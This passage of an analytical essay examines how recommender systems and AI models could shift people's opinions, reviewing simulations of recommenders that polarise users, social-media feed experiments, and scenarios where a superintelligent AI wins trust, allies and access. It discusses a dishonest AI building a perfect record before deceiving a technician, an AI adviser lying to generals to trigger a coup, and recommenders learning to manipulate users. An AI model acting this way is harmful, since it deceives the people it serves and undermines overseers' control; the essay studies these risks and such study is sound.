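Russell's argument also has a gap. He describes algorithms that maximise the probability of a click on the items they present, but a system that optimises only for the current click gains nothing from making the user more predictable later. The argument holds only if the recommender plans over a long sequence or some other process rewards long-term changes in users.

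### How a short-sighted system can learn to change its users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes such a process. A system can predict clicks more accurately by getting better at prediction or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. An incentive to change the users can exist without affecting what the system learns, because its training considers only immediate results. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive.

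The researchers used a simple game to test when hidden incentives start to matter. In every round, a program chooses between two moves, one of which earns half a point more now but lowers its score in the next round by a full point. Programs trained only on the current round's score almost always took the half point, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In large groups, the programs often learned to give up the half point. Programs that had given it up in the previous round tended to score better and so were more likely to be copied, even though they still weren't planning ahead.

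Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect on a simulated news site. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Copying the best recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This happened only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that recommenders that learn better are more likely to improve their results by changing users.

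The mix of users also changed, until nearly all were of a single type. A platform's audience can therefore become more extreme because moderates leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

Companies do something similar to copying the best recommenders. Narayanan describes how they test a new version of an algorithm on a random group of users and track how often those users open the app. If engineers keep the versions that do best, they may favour ones that change users in profitable ways, even though each version predicts only the next click. Such selection is plausible but probably weak, because most tests are too short to detect a change that takes six months, and a company can compare far fewer versions than the billions of clicks each version learns from.

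### Systems that plan ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a whole sequence of recommendations. They define user tampering as such a system manipulating its users' opinions to get more engagement later. Tampering is "learnable" if the system could gain by influencing users' opinions. The system "exploits" tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. That comparison would settle the dispute about extreme content on YouTube, but researchers can make it only in a simulation.

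In one study, a recommender showed each user 30 posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Posts from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The recommender knew only how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked.

It nevertheless learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to find out what the user clicked on. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. By the second half the user was more left-wing, and it showed them mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose opinions it couldn't influence, got posts that matched their existing tastes. The recommender also used this strategy on simulated users it had never encountered in training.

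A much cruder rule did about as well. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck to the source with the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one earned similar rewards. But the similar rewards also mean that, in this simulation, a company would lose little by using the safer rule.

Avoiding manipulation meant giving up more in another simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) modelled users whose tastes drifted towards whatever would make the posts they expected to see more enjoyable. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a recommender could engage them more. A recommender that planned ahead moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in a narrow range.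 A recommender that considered only the next choice pushed tastes the same way, but less strongly.

The researchers also trained a version with a penalty. This version got credit for posts that suited users' original tastes and for posts that suited the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same posts by users' original tastes |
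|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Planning ahead increased engagement by 31%, but the posts had become worthless by the users' original tastes. The penalty fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

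The users in all these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules for how those users changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation rule on studies of real social media users, although they greatly simplified it. Carroll and colleagues say they deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender would have an incentive to manipulate people. The results are good evidence that a simple learner will find a way to change its users if doing so is easy and rewarded, but they don't show that real people change so easily. Researchers can test that better by altering real feeds.

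### Feedback as a bottleneck

The recommender learned to polarise its users by trial and error, without any theory of politics. Real recommenders have far more data to learn from. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates more than half a million records of videos watched or skipped. Across all users, the platform may hold around a quadrillion records.

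A conversational AI has much less data to learn from. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. One heavy TikTok user produces about nine times that many records. Each conversation also required a willing participant and questions about their opinion. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific, a million conversations would cost about $2.4 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, but a billion would cost $2.4 billion. The company would also run short of people, since Prolific's 110,000 active American users would each have to hold about nine conversations to provide a million and about 9,000 to provide a billion.

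This suggests another bottleneck, which the product formula leaves out. AI developers train chatbots mostly on text and on ratings of their answers. That can teach a model what people believe and how they argue, but it gives the model little practice at trying to change someone's mind and finding out whether it worked. Greater intelligence may not make up for that lack of practice. The most useful feedback is also slow. Most of the AI's effect in the expert study had faded after ten months, so an AI that learned only from people's immediate reactions might get better at producing changes that don't last. It could test many messages at once, but it would still have to wait months to see which effects lasted.

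A company with a popular chatbot has a cheaper source of evidence about what persuades people, because its users often discuss controversial subjects and some eventually write that the chatbot has convinced them. But people also say this to be polite or to end an argument, and many who do change their minds never mention it.

Recommenders have a similar problem, despite all their data. A click doesn't show whether the user believed the post, and a person may reply to an insult because they reject it. From a quadrillion records of viewing and clicking, a system can learn a great deal about what gets attention, but much less about what changes opinions. Even at getting attention, recommenders are only modestly successful. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with little more than 5%. He attributes this to people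 being hard to predict and thinks recommenders are powerful mainly in the aggregate.

One reply to the feedback argument is that general ability can replace practice. Commercial models told only to concentrate on facts beat champion debaters and veteran canvassers, and the reward model in the *Science* experiments barely improved such models. So lack of practice doesn't seem to limit today's models in short conversations, unless 56,283 conversations were far too few to learn from. The reply is less convincing for skills well beyond any human's, because the text models learn from contains no examples of them.

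Another reply is that an AI could practise on simulated people. Carroll and colleagues tested a simple version of this by training a model to imitate their users from 7,500 records of ten choices each, and then training a recommender on the imitation. With the original users, this recommender had an engagement score of 6.40, compared with 7.49 for the one trained directly on them and 5.71 for the one that considered only the next choice. Training on the imitation therefore captured about two-fifths of the gain from planning ahead.

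The conditions were favourable, since the users were simple and the researchers built the way users choose between posts into the imitation model. Real people are much harder to imitate. A superintelligence could presumably build a better imitation from the same records, but records of what people clicked on may contain few examples of people being talked out of a firm belief.

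## What experiments on social media feeds found

To find out how easily feeds change people's politics, researchers have rearranged the feeds of tens of thousands of users, or paid them to give up social media for a while, and then asked about their political views. The largest group of experiments took place around the 2020 American presidential election. Academics ran them jointly with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and could alter participants' feeds directly. Researchers later studied X without the company's help, by paying people to change a setting or giving them a browser extension that reordered posts before they appeared.

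### What people saw and how long they stayed

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave one to a random group of Facebook and Instagram users for three months, with more than 20,000 people in the experiment on each platform. These users spent much less time on the platforms than people who kept the ranked feed, and Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that their time on TikTok rose by 36%. On Facebook, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half.

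In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), part of the same project, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news and clicked on fewer posts. By Iyer's figures, they also spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group (64% more than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the control group).

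In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the worry that social media traps people in "echo chambers", where they hear only from their own side. They moved all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics lower in the feed. Among 23,377 users, these posts fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. People spent about as much time on Facebook as before. They also became more likely to like, share or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the cut.

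Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people to deactivate their accounts. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The others, the control group, got $25 to stay away for one week. Facebook users in the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the app. People who gave it up moved roughly a quarter of that time to Instagram, other social apps and news apps. After the payments ended, they still spent 23% less time on Facebook than the control group for the rest of the year.

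In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paid American users to use one feed or the other, assigned at random, for seven weeks; 4,965 completed the final survey. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied about 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied a larger share in the algorithmic feed.

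In a Twitter study by Smitha Milli and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users rated tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and tweets from a chronological feed. The algorithm favoured angry tweets that attacked the other side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Ranking tweets by what users said they valued reduced the anger and hostility, but risked creating more of an echo chamber. However, users reported their reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last until the next day.

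### Feelings towards the other party

Affective polarisation is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. Political scientists often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 degrees.

Two experiments tested whether changing which posts people saw would change these feelings. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes down the feed for some users and up for others. Feelings toward the other party warmed by about 2 degrees among people who saw fewer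 of these posts and cooled by about as much among those who saw more.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. One moved up posts that software rated as compassionate or curious and moved down insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted would interest both Republicans and Democrats, and a third added news from 95 outlets. The 9,386 participants used the study's browser extension between September 2024 and February 2025. On average, the new rankings narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees.

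| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | No reshared posts on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
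| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook | 6 weeks | −0.031 SD, not significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or up on X | 10 days | About 2 degrees either way |
| Stray and colleagues | New rankings on three platforms | Up to 6 months | −0.027 SD, or 1.5 degrees |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Giving up Facebook had a slightly larger estimated effect than the new rankings, 0.031 SD against 0.027. The researchers counted only the rankings effect as a finding, because the Facebook estimate did not meet the standard they had set to account for testing several outcomes. Both effects are small. Allcott and colleagues cite research in which American affective polarisation has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so either change would undo at most a year and a half of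 that growth.

Nyhan's and Piccardi's results probably differ because the two experiments changed what people saw in different ways. Nyhan and colleagues changed whom the posts came from, and most posts from a like-minded friend are about everyday subjects such as children, pets or dinner. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% of views to 2.81%, or about one fewer a day. Piccardi and colleagues singled out hostile posts. They also note that earlier experiments that showed people more from the other party had mixed results, with polarisation falling in one and rising in another.

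Participants who saw the new rankings reported fewer good experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it did not change the feeds on people's phones. More than 17,000 people installed it, but only 3,739 responded to the last survey, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

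### Knowledge and opinions on policy

Feeds have a clearer effect on what people know. In the American experiment, giving up Facebook lowered users' knowledge of recent news by about 0.1 SD. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* found an effect in the same direction in an experiment during the 2022 French election. People without Facebook in the American experiment were also less likely to believe three false stories, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots, but the overall improvement in spotting falsehoods was too small to be statistically significant. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) followed Americans through the 2020 election and the pandemic and found that people who spent more time on social media were no worse at telling true claims from false ones. The study did not assign anyone to use social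 media more or less, so its evidence is weaker than an experiment's.

Most of the experiments found no change in opinions on policy. Cutting like-minded posts by a third had no measurable effect on any of eight sets of political attitudes, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. Giving up Facebook or Instagram did not make people's views more or less partisan on eight issues, such as immigration and policing, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.04 SD.

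Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations more directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant affected what people chose to watch but had little effect on their views about policy. Each person used the site for only one short sitting, so the experiment didn't measure the effects of years of watching.

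X's algorithm is the main exception. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 SD, or 3 points on a 100-point scale if the SD is 25. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

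This result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen to turn the algorithm off before the experiment, and they may react to it unusually. The change also seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. The algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone, but Democrats' views hardly moved, as theories of vigilance would predict.

X's feed may have changed opinions when Facebook's didn't partly because it showed more politics. About half the posts in the X feeds were political, compared with about 7% of what the median American saw on Facebook. The researchers defined political posts differently, but that can't explain so large a gap. The average participant in Nyhan's control group saw 267 posts a day. If 7% were political and just over half of those came from like-minded sources, participants saw about ten like-minded political posts a day, and the experiment removed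 three or four of them. So although the experiment changed people's feeds a great deal, it barely changed how much political persuasion they saw.

The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment had the same difficulty, and it moved opinion less than a third as far as X's algorithm, which selects posts but doesn't write them. One open conversation with a chatbot moved opinion three times as far as seven weeks of the feed, but this comparison favors the conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately and on one subject instead of several.

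### Votes, and a message to 61 million people

Giving up Facebook may have reduced Trump's vote. The estimated effect on the two-party vote was 1.16 percentage points, about what would happen if 1.3% of Trump's voters switched to Joe Biden. It narrowly missed the researchers' standard for a significant result, and giving up Instagram had no such effect. The direction agrees with the later finding that X's algorithm moved people to the right, but the Facebook result is weak evidence of a general pattern because it is a single estimate that missed significance, and a platform's effect can depend on its owner and the year.

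Neither platform detectably affected whether people voted, but the experiment could rule out only changes larger than about 1.6 percentage points. About 231 million Americans used Facebook each month in late 2020, so even a one-point change in turnout among them would involve about 2.3 million people.

An earlier Facebook experiment was large enough to detect a much smaller effect. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook reminded users to vote, and Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) compared what different users did next in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. They matched 6 million of the users to public voting records. According to their follow-up paper, *Social influence and political mobilization*, the reminder led about 60,000 more people to vote. That is one for every thousand users, or about one-sixteenth of the smallest effect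 the 2020 experiment could rule out.

Another 280,000 people voted because a friend had seen the reminder, which brings the total to 340,000. The effect spread only between close friends, who probably also knew each other offline. Most users saw the reminder with photographs of friends who had clicked a button saying "I voted". A smaller group saw it without the photographs, and their turnout was no higher than that of people who saw no reminder. The reminder's effect depended heavily on its reach and on people's trust in their friends, and very little on clever wording.

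A reminder shown to everyone brings out supporters of both parties, so it may not change who wins, but a platform could change the result by showing it to only one side. In a state with 5 million users divided equally between two parties, reminding only one party's 2.5 million supporters would gain that party 2,500 votes, at one extra voter per thousand. That is nearly five times the 537-vote margin that decided Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. If the reminder also brought out users' friends at the 2010 rate, the total would rise to about 14,000, though some of those friends would support the other party.

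The platform would have got this result by getting people to act on a preference they already had, as the AIs in the petition experiments mostly did, without changing anybody's mind. A tiny effect may be enough for a persuader who can reach millions of people and wants them to do something easy that they already favour. The same effect is almost useless against the technician at the isolated computer, who would have a one in a thousand chance of giving in.

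### Could the experiments have missed larger effects?

The most common complaint about these experiments is that a few weeks or months are too short. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their experiment can't measure how years of Facebook had already affected its users. Someone who became more partisan in 2014 won't necessarily become less so after three months of a different feed in 2020. But if effects built up steadily, longer experiments should find larger ones, and so far they haven't. Using new rankings for months narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees, slightly less than the 2 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found after ten days. The two experiments changed different things, so this comparison is only a rough check.

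A feed algorithm's effects may last after it is turned off, because it can change whom people follow. People who switched on X's algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Chronological feeds show only accounts a person has chosen to follow, so turning the algorithm off would not have removed those posts. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why the Meta experiments found no effect from removing the algorithm, since it had already helped participants choose whom to follow.

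That explanation works for the chronological feed but not for deactivation, which removes the followed accounts along with everything else. The small effects of deactivation would have to mean that the opinions themselves had lasted, or that people got similar material elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues point instead to signs that deactivation does have political effects, such as a possible loss of votes for Trump and a 2018 experiment in which giving up Facebook made people's views on issues less polarised.

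Another objection is that the experiments changed the feed of one person at a time. If everyone's feed became less hostile, politicians and journalists might write different posts, and friends might argue less offline. Similarly, Iyer notes that participants with a chronological feed still had friends with ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends passed on. More than four-fifths of the voting message's effect came through friends, and an experiment that looked only at the people who saw the message would have missed that part. If the same ratio held for affective polarisation, an effect of 0.03 SD would become about 0.17 SD. Nobody knows whether it does, and reminding a friend to vote is easier than making them like the other party.

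There are also reasons to doubt that the network as a whole has an enormous hidden effect. Americans had been growing more polarised for decades before social media existed. Levi Boxell and colleagues found that, between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as older Americans.

After the 2020 election, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced the misinformation seen by the control group in the chronological-feed experiment, which made the ordinary algorithm look better than it normally was. Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, found traces of the emergency measures in data on 130,448 widely shared links.

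The criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from untrustworthy sources, but it weakens the findings about attitudes less. The deactivation experiment ended on election day, before these changes could have had much influence, and it also found little effect on polarisation. Still, Facebook had been limiting partisan material for some time by then, so all the 2020 experiments tested a less partisan platform than the one people had worried about in 2016.

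Critics have also questioned the choice of experiments. A contributor to Tech Policy Press's *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that a chronological feed is not a realistic alternative for Facebook, because it would show every post from every group a person had joined and reward whoever posted most often. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, who called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda". The Facebook experiments mostly removed things from people's feeds, partly for ethical reasons. Adding hostile or one-sided posts could have a larger effect than removing them, although the two effects were about equal in Piccardi's experiment.

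### Feeds that try to persuade

Social media feeds already have the access to people that sceptics say a persuader lacks. Facebook held its users' attention for 43 minutes a day and had a great deal of data about them, and people came back without being paid. Reach and attention in the product formula were therefore high, yet large changes to the feed moved opinions by a tenth of a standard deviation at most, and usually by too little to measure. This makes it hard to believe that access is enough by itself, and even a persuader with a billion users would still need content that changes their minds.

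The usual reply is that these systems were designed to hold people's attention rather than change their beliefs. That is true of the ranking algorithms, which might show cookery videos simply because people watch them. Their weak effects therefore don't set a limit on how persuasive a system with a political aim could be.

Some of the evidence does involve people with an aim, since campaigns buy adverts on these platforms to win elections. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment in which researchers removed all political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. Among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, they detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. But the campaigns had aimed most of their presidential adverts at their own supporters, and the most common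 purpose was fundraising, so few of the adverts were attempts to win over opposing voters.

Stray and colleagues tested five rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Experts helped select the rankings, and language models were used to assess the posts. The rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would also cover phones and give people a reason to write different posts. Even so, the effect was small for a system that could reorder feeds on three platforms for months.

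None of these systems learned from its results. The researchers fixed each ranking in advance, and a post moved up because a model judged it compassionate, whether or not it had ever softened anyone's views. A platform could instead train its ranking on users' answers to survey questions. Stray and colleagues put one survey question into participants' feeds each week to measure the effects of their rankings. If Facebook did the same and only one in a hundred of its American users replied, it would get more than 2 million answers a week.

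## Can intelligence win the channels it lacks?

Facebook's ranking software has people's attention because a company built an app and people installed it. The strongest reply to the bottleneck argument is that a superintelligence could win an audience, trust and human help for itself. A shortage of any of these would then only delay it, much as a shortage of money delays a clever entrepreneur.

Better recruiting could turn a shrinking movement into a growing one. The Unification Church kept nearly 4% of its workshop guests as lasting members. If each lasting member brought 20 guests before leaving (an invented number), each would produce 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 new members. 100 founders would then lead to 80 members, who would lead to 64, and the movement would die out after about 500 people in total. If better recruiters kept 6% of guests, each member would produce 1.2 new ones, and the tenth round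 of recruitment alone would bring in about 620 people.

With an audience of fixed size, raising the conversion rate from 4% to 6% increases the number of converts by half. When converts bring in the next audience, the same improvement turns a shrinking movement into a growing one. The example shows that greater skill can increase reach, which premise 3 of the bottleneck argument leaves out. This holds even if, as a sceptic can answer, such growth runs out because members approach their most receptive friends first and newspapers start printing warnings.

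### How an AI could gain access

The most ordinary way for an AI to gain these channels is to be useful. Beth Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion*, when GPT-3 was still an advanced language model, that persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". Campaigns get a few minutes with a voter, while friends and partners get thousands of hours and probably have much more influence. An AI that people chose to spend time with would have those hours too, even if it were no more persuasive per minute than a person. Barnes agrees with the sceptics about what limits persuaders today, but concludes that AI could overcome that limit.

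Barnes describes two products that might work this way. One is a companion that, after some months, influences its user's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant that is right about everything the user can check, so the user starts trusting it about things they can't check and lets it filter the news. Barnes gave each a 30% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. Barnes gave half that chance, 15%, to a system that could win the trust of a listener who knew it might be lying, but calls these numbers "very made-up".

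Regular contact could also make up for persuasion fading over time. Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't need to change someone permanently if the person comes back before the effect wears off. Conversations with GPT-4o kept about 40% of their effect after a month. If each monthly conversation added 10 points, the total effect would eventually settle at about 17 points after each conversation and 7 just before the next. This assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, since people who heard the covert chatbot's argument more often were no more persuaded.

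A record of good advice is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. Suppose the isolated AI gives the technician 100 warnings about the cooling system and every one proves correct. An honest AI would do that, but so would a dishonest one waiting for the right moment to deceive. If the technician initially thought there was a 50% chance that the AI was honest, the estimate should still be 50%. The record would help only if a dishonest AI tended to make mistakes that an honest one wouldn't. If a dishonest AI got 2% of its warnings wrong, it would get all 100 right only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and the technician could be 88% sure that the AI was honest (1 ÷ 1.13).

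A more intelligent AI would make fewer mistakes whatever its intentions, so a good record would be weaker evidence that its intentions are good. Most people probably don't reason this way. A colleague who has been right for months seems trustworthy, and when the colleague is human, that impression is usually correct.

An AI could also earn money through paid work and use it to buy adverts or hire people. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $74 per person persuaded. At that rate, $1 million would change about 13,500 minds about college tuition. Money can buy a channel for persuasion, though paying people isn't itself persuasion. The AI would still need a way to hold the money, which normally means a person or company with a bank account.

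That person would be a human ally, and allies can supply trust as well as access. A politician who asks an AI what to say already has an audience's trust, so the audience doesn't have to trust the AI. AISI lists reports of extremist groups using AI to scale up their recruitment, but doesn't say how well this worked.

An ally doesn't have to agree with the AI about much. Linch counts changing what people think *others* believe as a form of persuasion, such as convincing someone that all the other generals support a coup. If each general will join only when the rest have joined, falsely telling each one that the rest have joined can lead them all to do so, without changing anyone's opinion of the government. An AI adviser that carried messages between the generals would be well placed to do this, and would need their trust more than brilliant arguments.

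Finally, software can run in many copies. A thousand copies can each spend three weeks getting to know a different person, and no human cult leader has time to do that with a thousand people. This advantage comes from the number of copies, but a superintelligence would know how to use it.

### The access people already give

More than a billion people use AI without having been tricked into it. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot and coding agent. In more than half of them, people handed over consequential tasks. Many users therefore let AI do work whose results matter to them, though this doesn't mean they also handed over the final decision.

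Some users also want company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, though only 8% did so every week. Most people who sought such support used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few used companion apps.

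These people then took part in a four-week trial that AISI ran with the University of Oxford. Every weekday they talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes, either about their feelings and personal lives or about British politics. The chatbots all ran on the same open model but differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding it made the chatbot joke, claim to have feelings and confide in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal.

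People who talked to the warmer chatbots felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and 10 points better understood, than people who talked to the colder ones. They were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. At first, people found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at parting grew over the same weeks, which suggests that, on average, people came to want the warm chatbot more even as they enjoyed it less.

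At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Four weeks with a warm chatbot brought no detectable improvement in users' mental health or social lives.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individuals came to want the AI more while liking it less. Random changes alone could produce about that figure, because people were sorted into four groups by whether their wanting and liking had each gone up or down. The comparison between chatbots is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold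 one.

None of this took much intelligence. The model was far smaller than the leading ones, and the same model produced both the attachment and the indifference. Attachment peaked at half the maximum warmth setting. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the neutral setting to that peak.

Developers may have made models warm without intending to, because they often train them on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, likewise argues that training for short-term preferences may select for features like warmth.

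The trial supports the claim that an AI can quickly give people a reason to come back. It provides less evidence about persuasion, because the researchers didn't have the chatbots try to change anyone's mind about politics or ask anyone for a big favour. Warmth raised reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice, by just under 3 points, a small gain for an AI trying to become someone's trusted adviser in a month.

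Users who are attached to an AI may still act on its behalf. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI agreed to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned the campaign or that users needed it to. They wanted to keep the model, so they pressured the company that could switch it off. This is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone worried about AI winning allies. But the campaign kept the model available for only about six more months, and the company then removed it even though it had a commercial reason to please its customers.

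### When people hand over their judgement

People also ask AI what to do in their private lives. Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that Claude could seriously undermine a user's judgement. Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 risked badly distorting the user's beliefs about reality, and about one in 6,000 risked leading the user to act against their own values. In some of these, Claude wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which the users sent and later regretted.

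These people asked Claude what to do and accepted the answer with little resistance, mostly without Claude pushing them in any direction. They also gave conversations with moderate or severe risk more thumbs-up ratings than usual, although ratings fell below normal when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's words or value judgements. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, and one in 6,000 of those conversations risked leading the person to act against their values, about 170,000 conversations a week would carry that risk. The rate may differ for other chatbots, and Anthropic measured the potential for harm but could rarely confirm that harm had occurred.

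The users in these cases were often vulnerable. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) describes an experiment on people whose job is to exercise judgement. It tested the usual assumption that an expert who works with an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. For the experiment, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with the coding agent Claude Code. The specialists had to estimate how much an advice programme had raised farm productivity, then recommend expanding or ending it.

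The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

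The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, so they picked a given option about 72 points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Of those who had taken a side before the agent gave its view, 60% switched when it disagreed with them, 53 points more than when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

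This effect is far larger than any found in the experiments on political opinion, but the agent had an easier task. Both options were reasonable, so a specialist lost little by following the agent. In most cases the agent spoke first, and the specialist may not have had an opinion yet. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have been persuaded or may just have gone along with the agent. The technician deciding about the cable, by contrast, has a firm view and a rule to follow.

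The specialists also had good reason to value the agent's help. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that analysts using AI finished in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. An employer seeing those figures would probably want every analyst to use the agent. Intelligence, or at least competence, earns the agent access here, and that access gives it influence over questions that competence can't settle.

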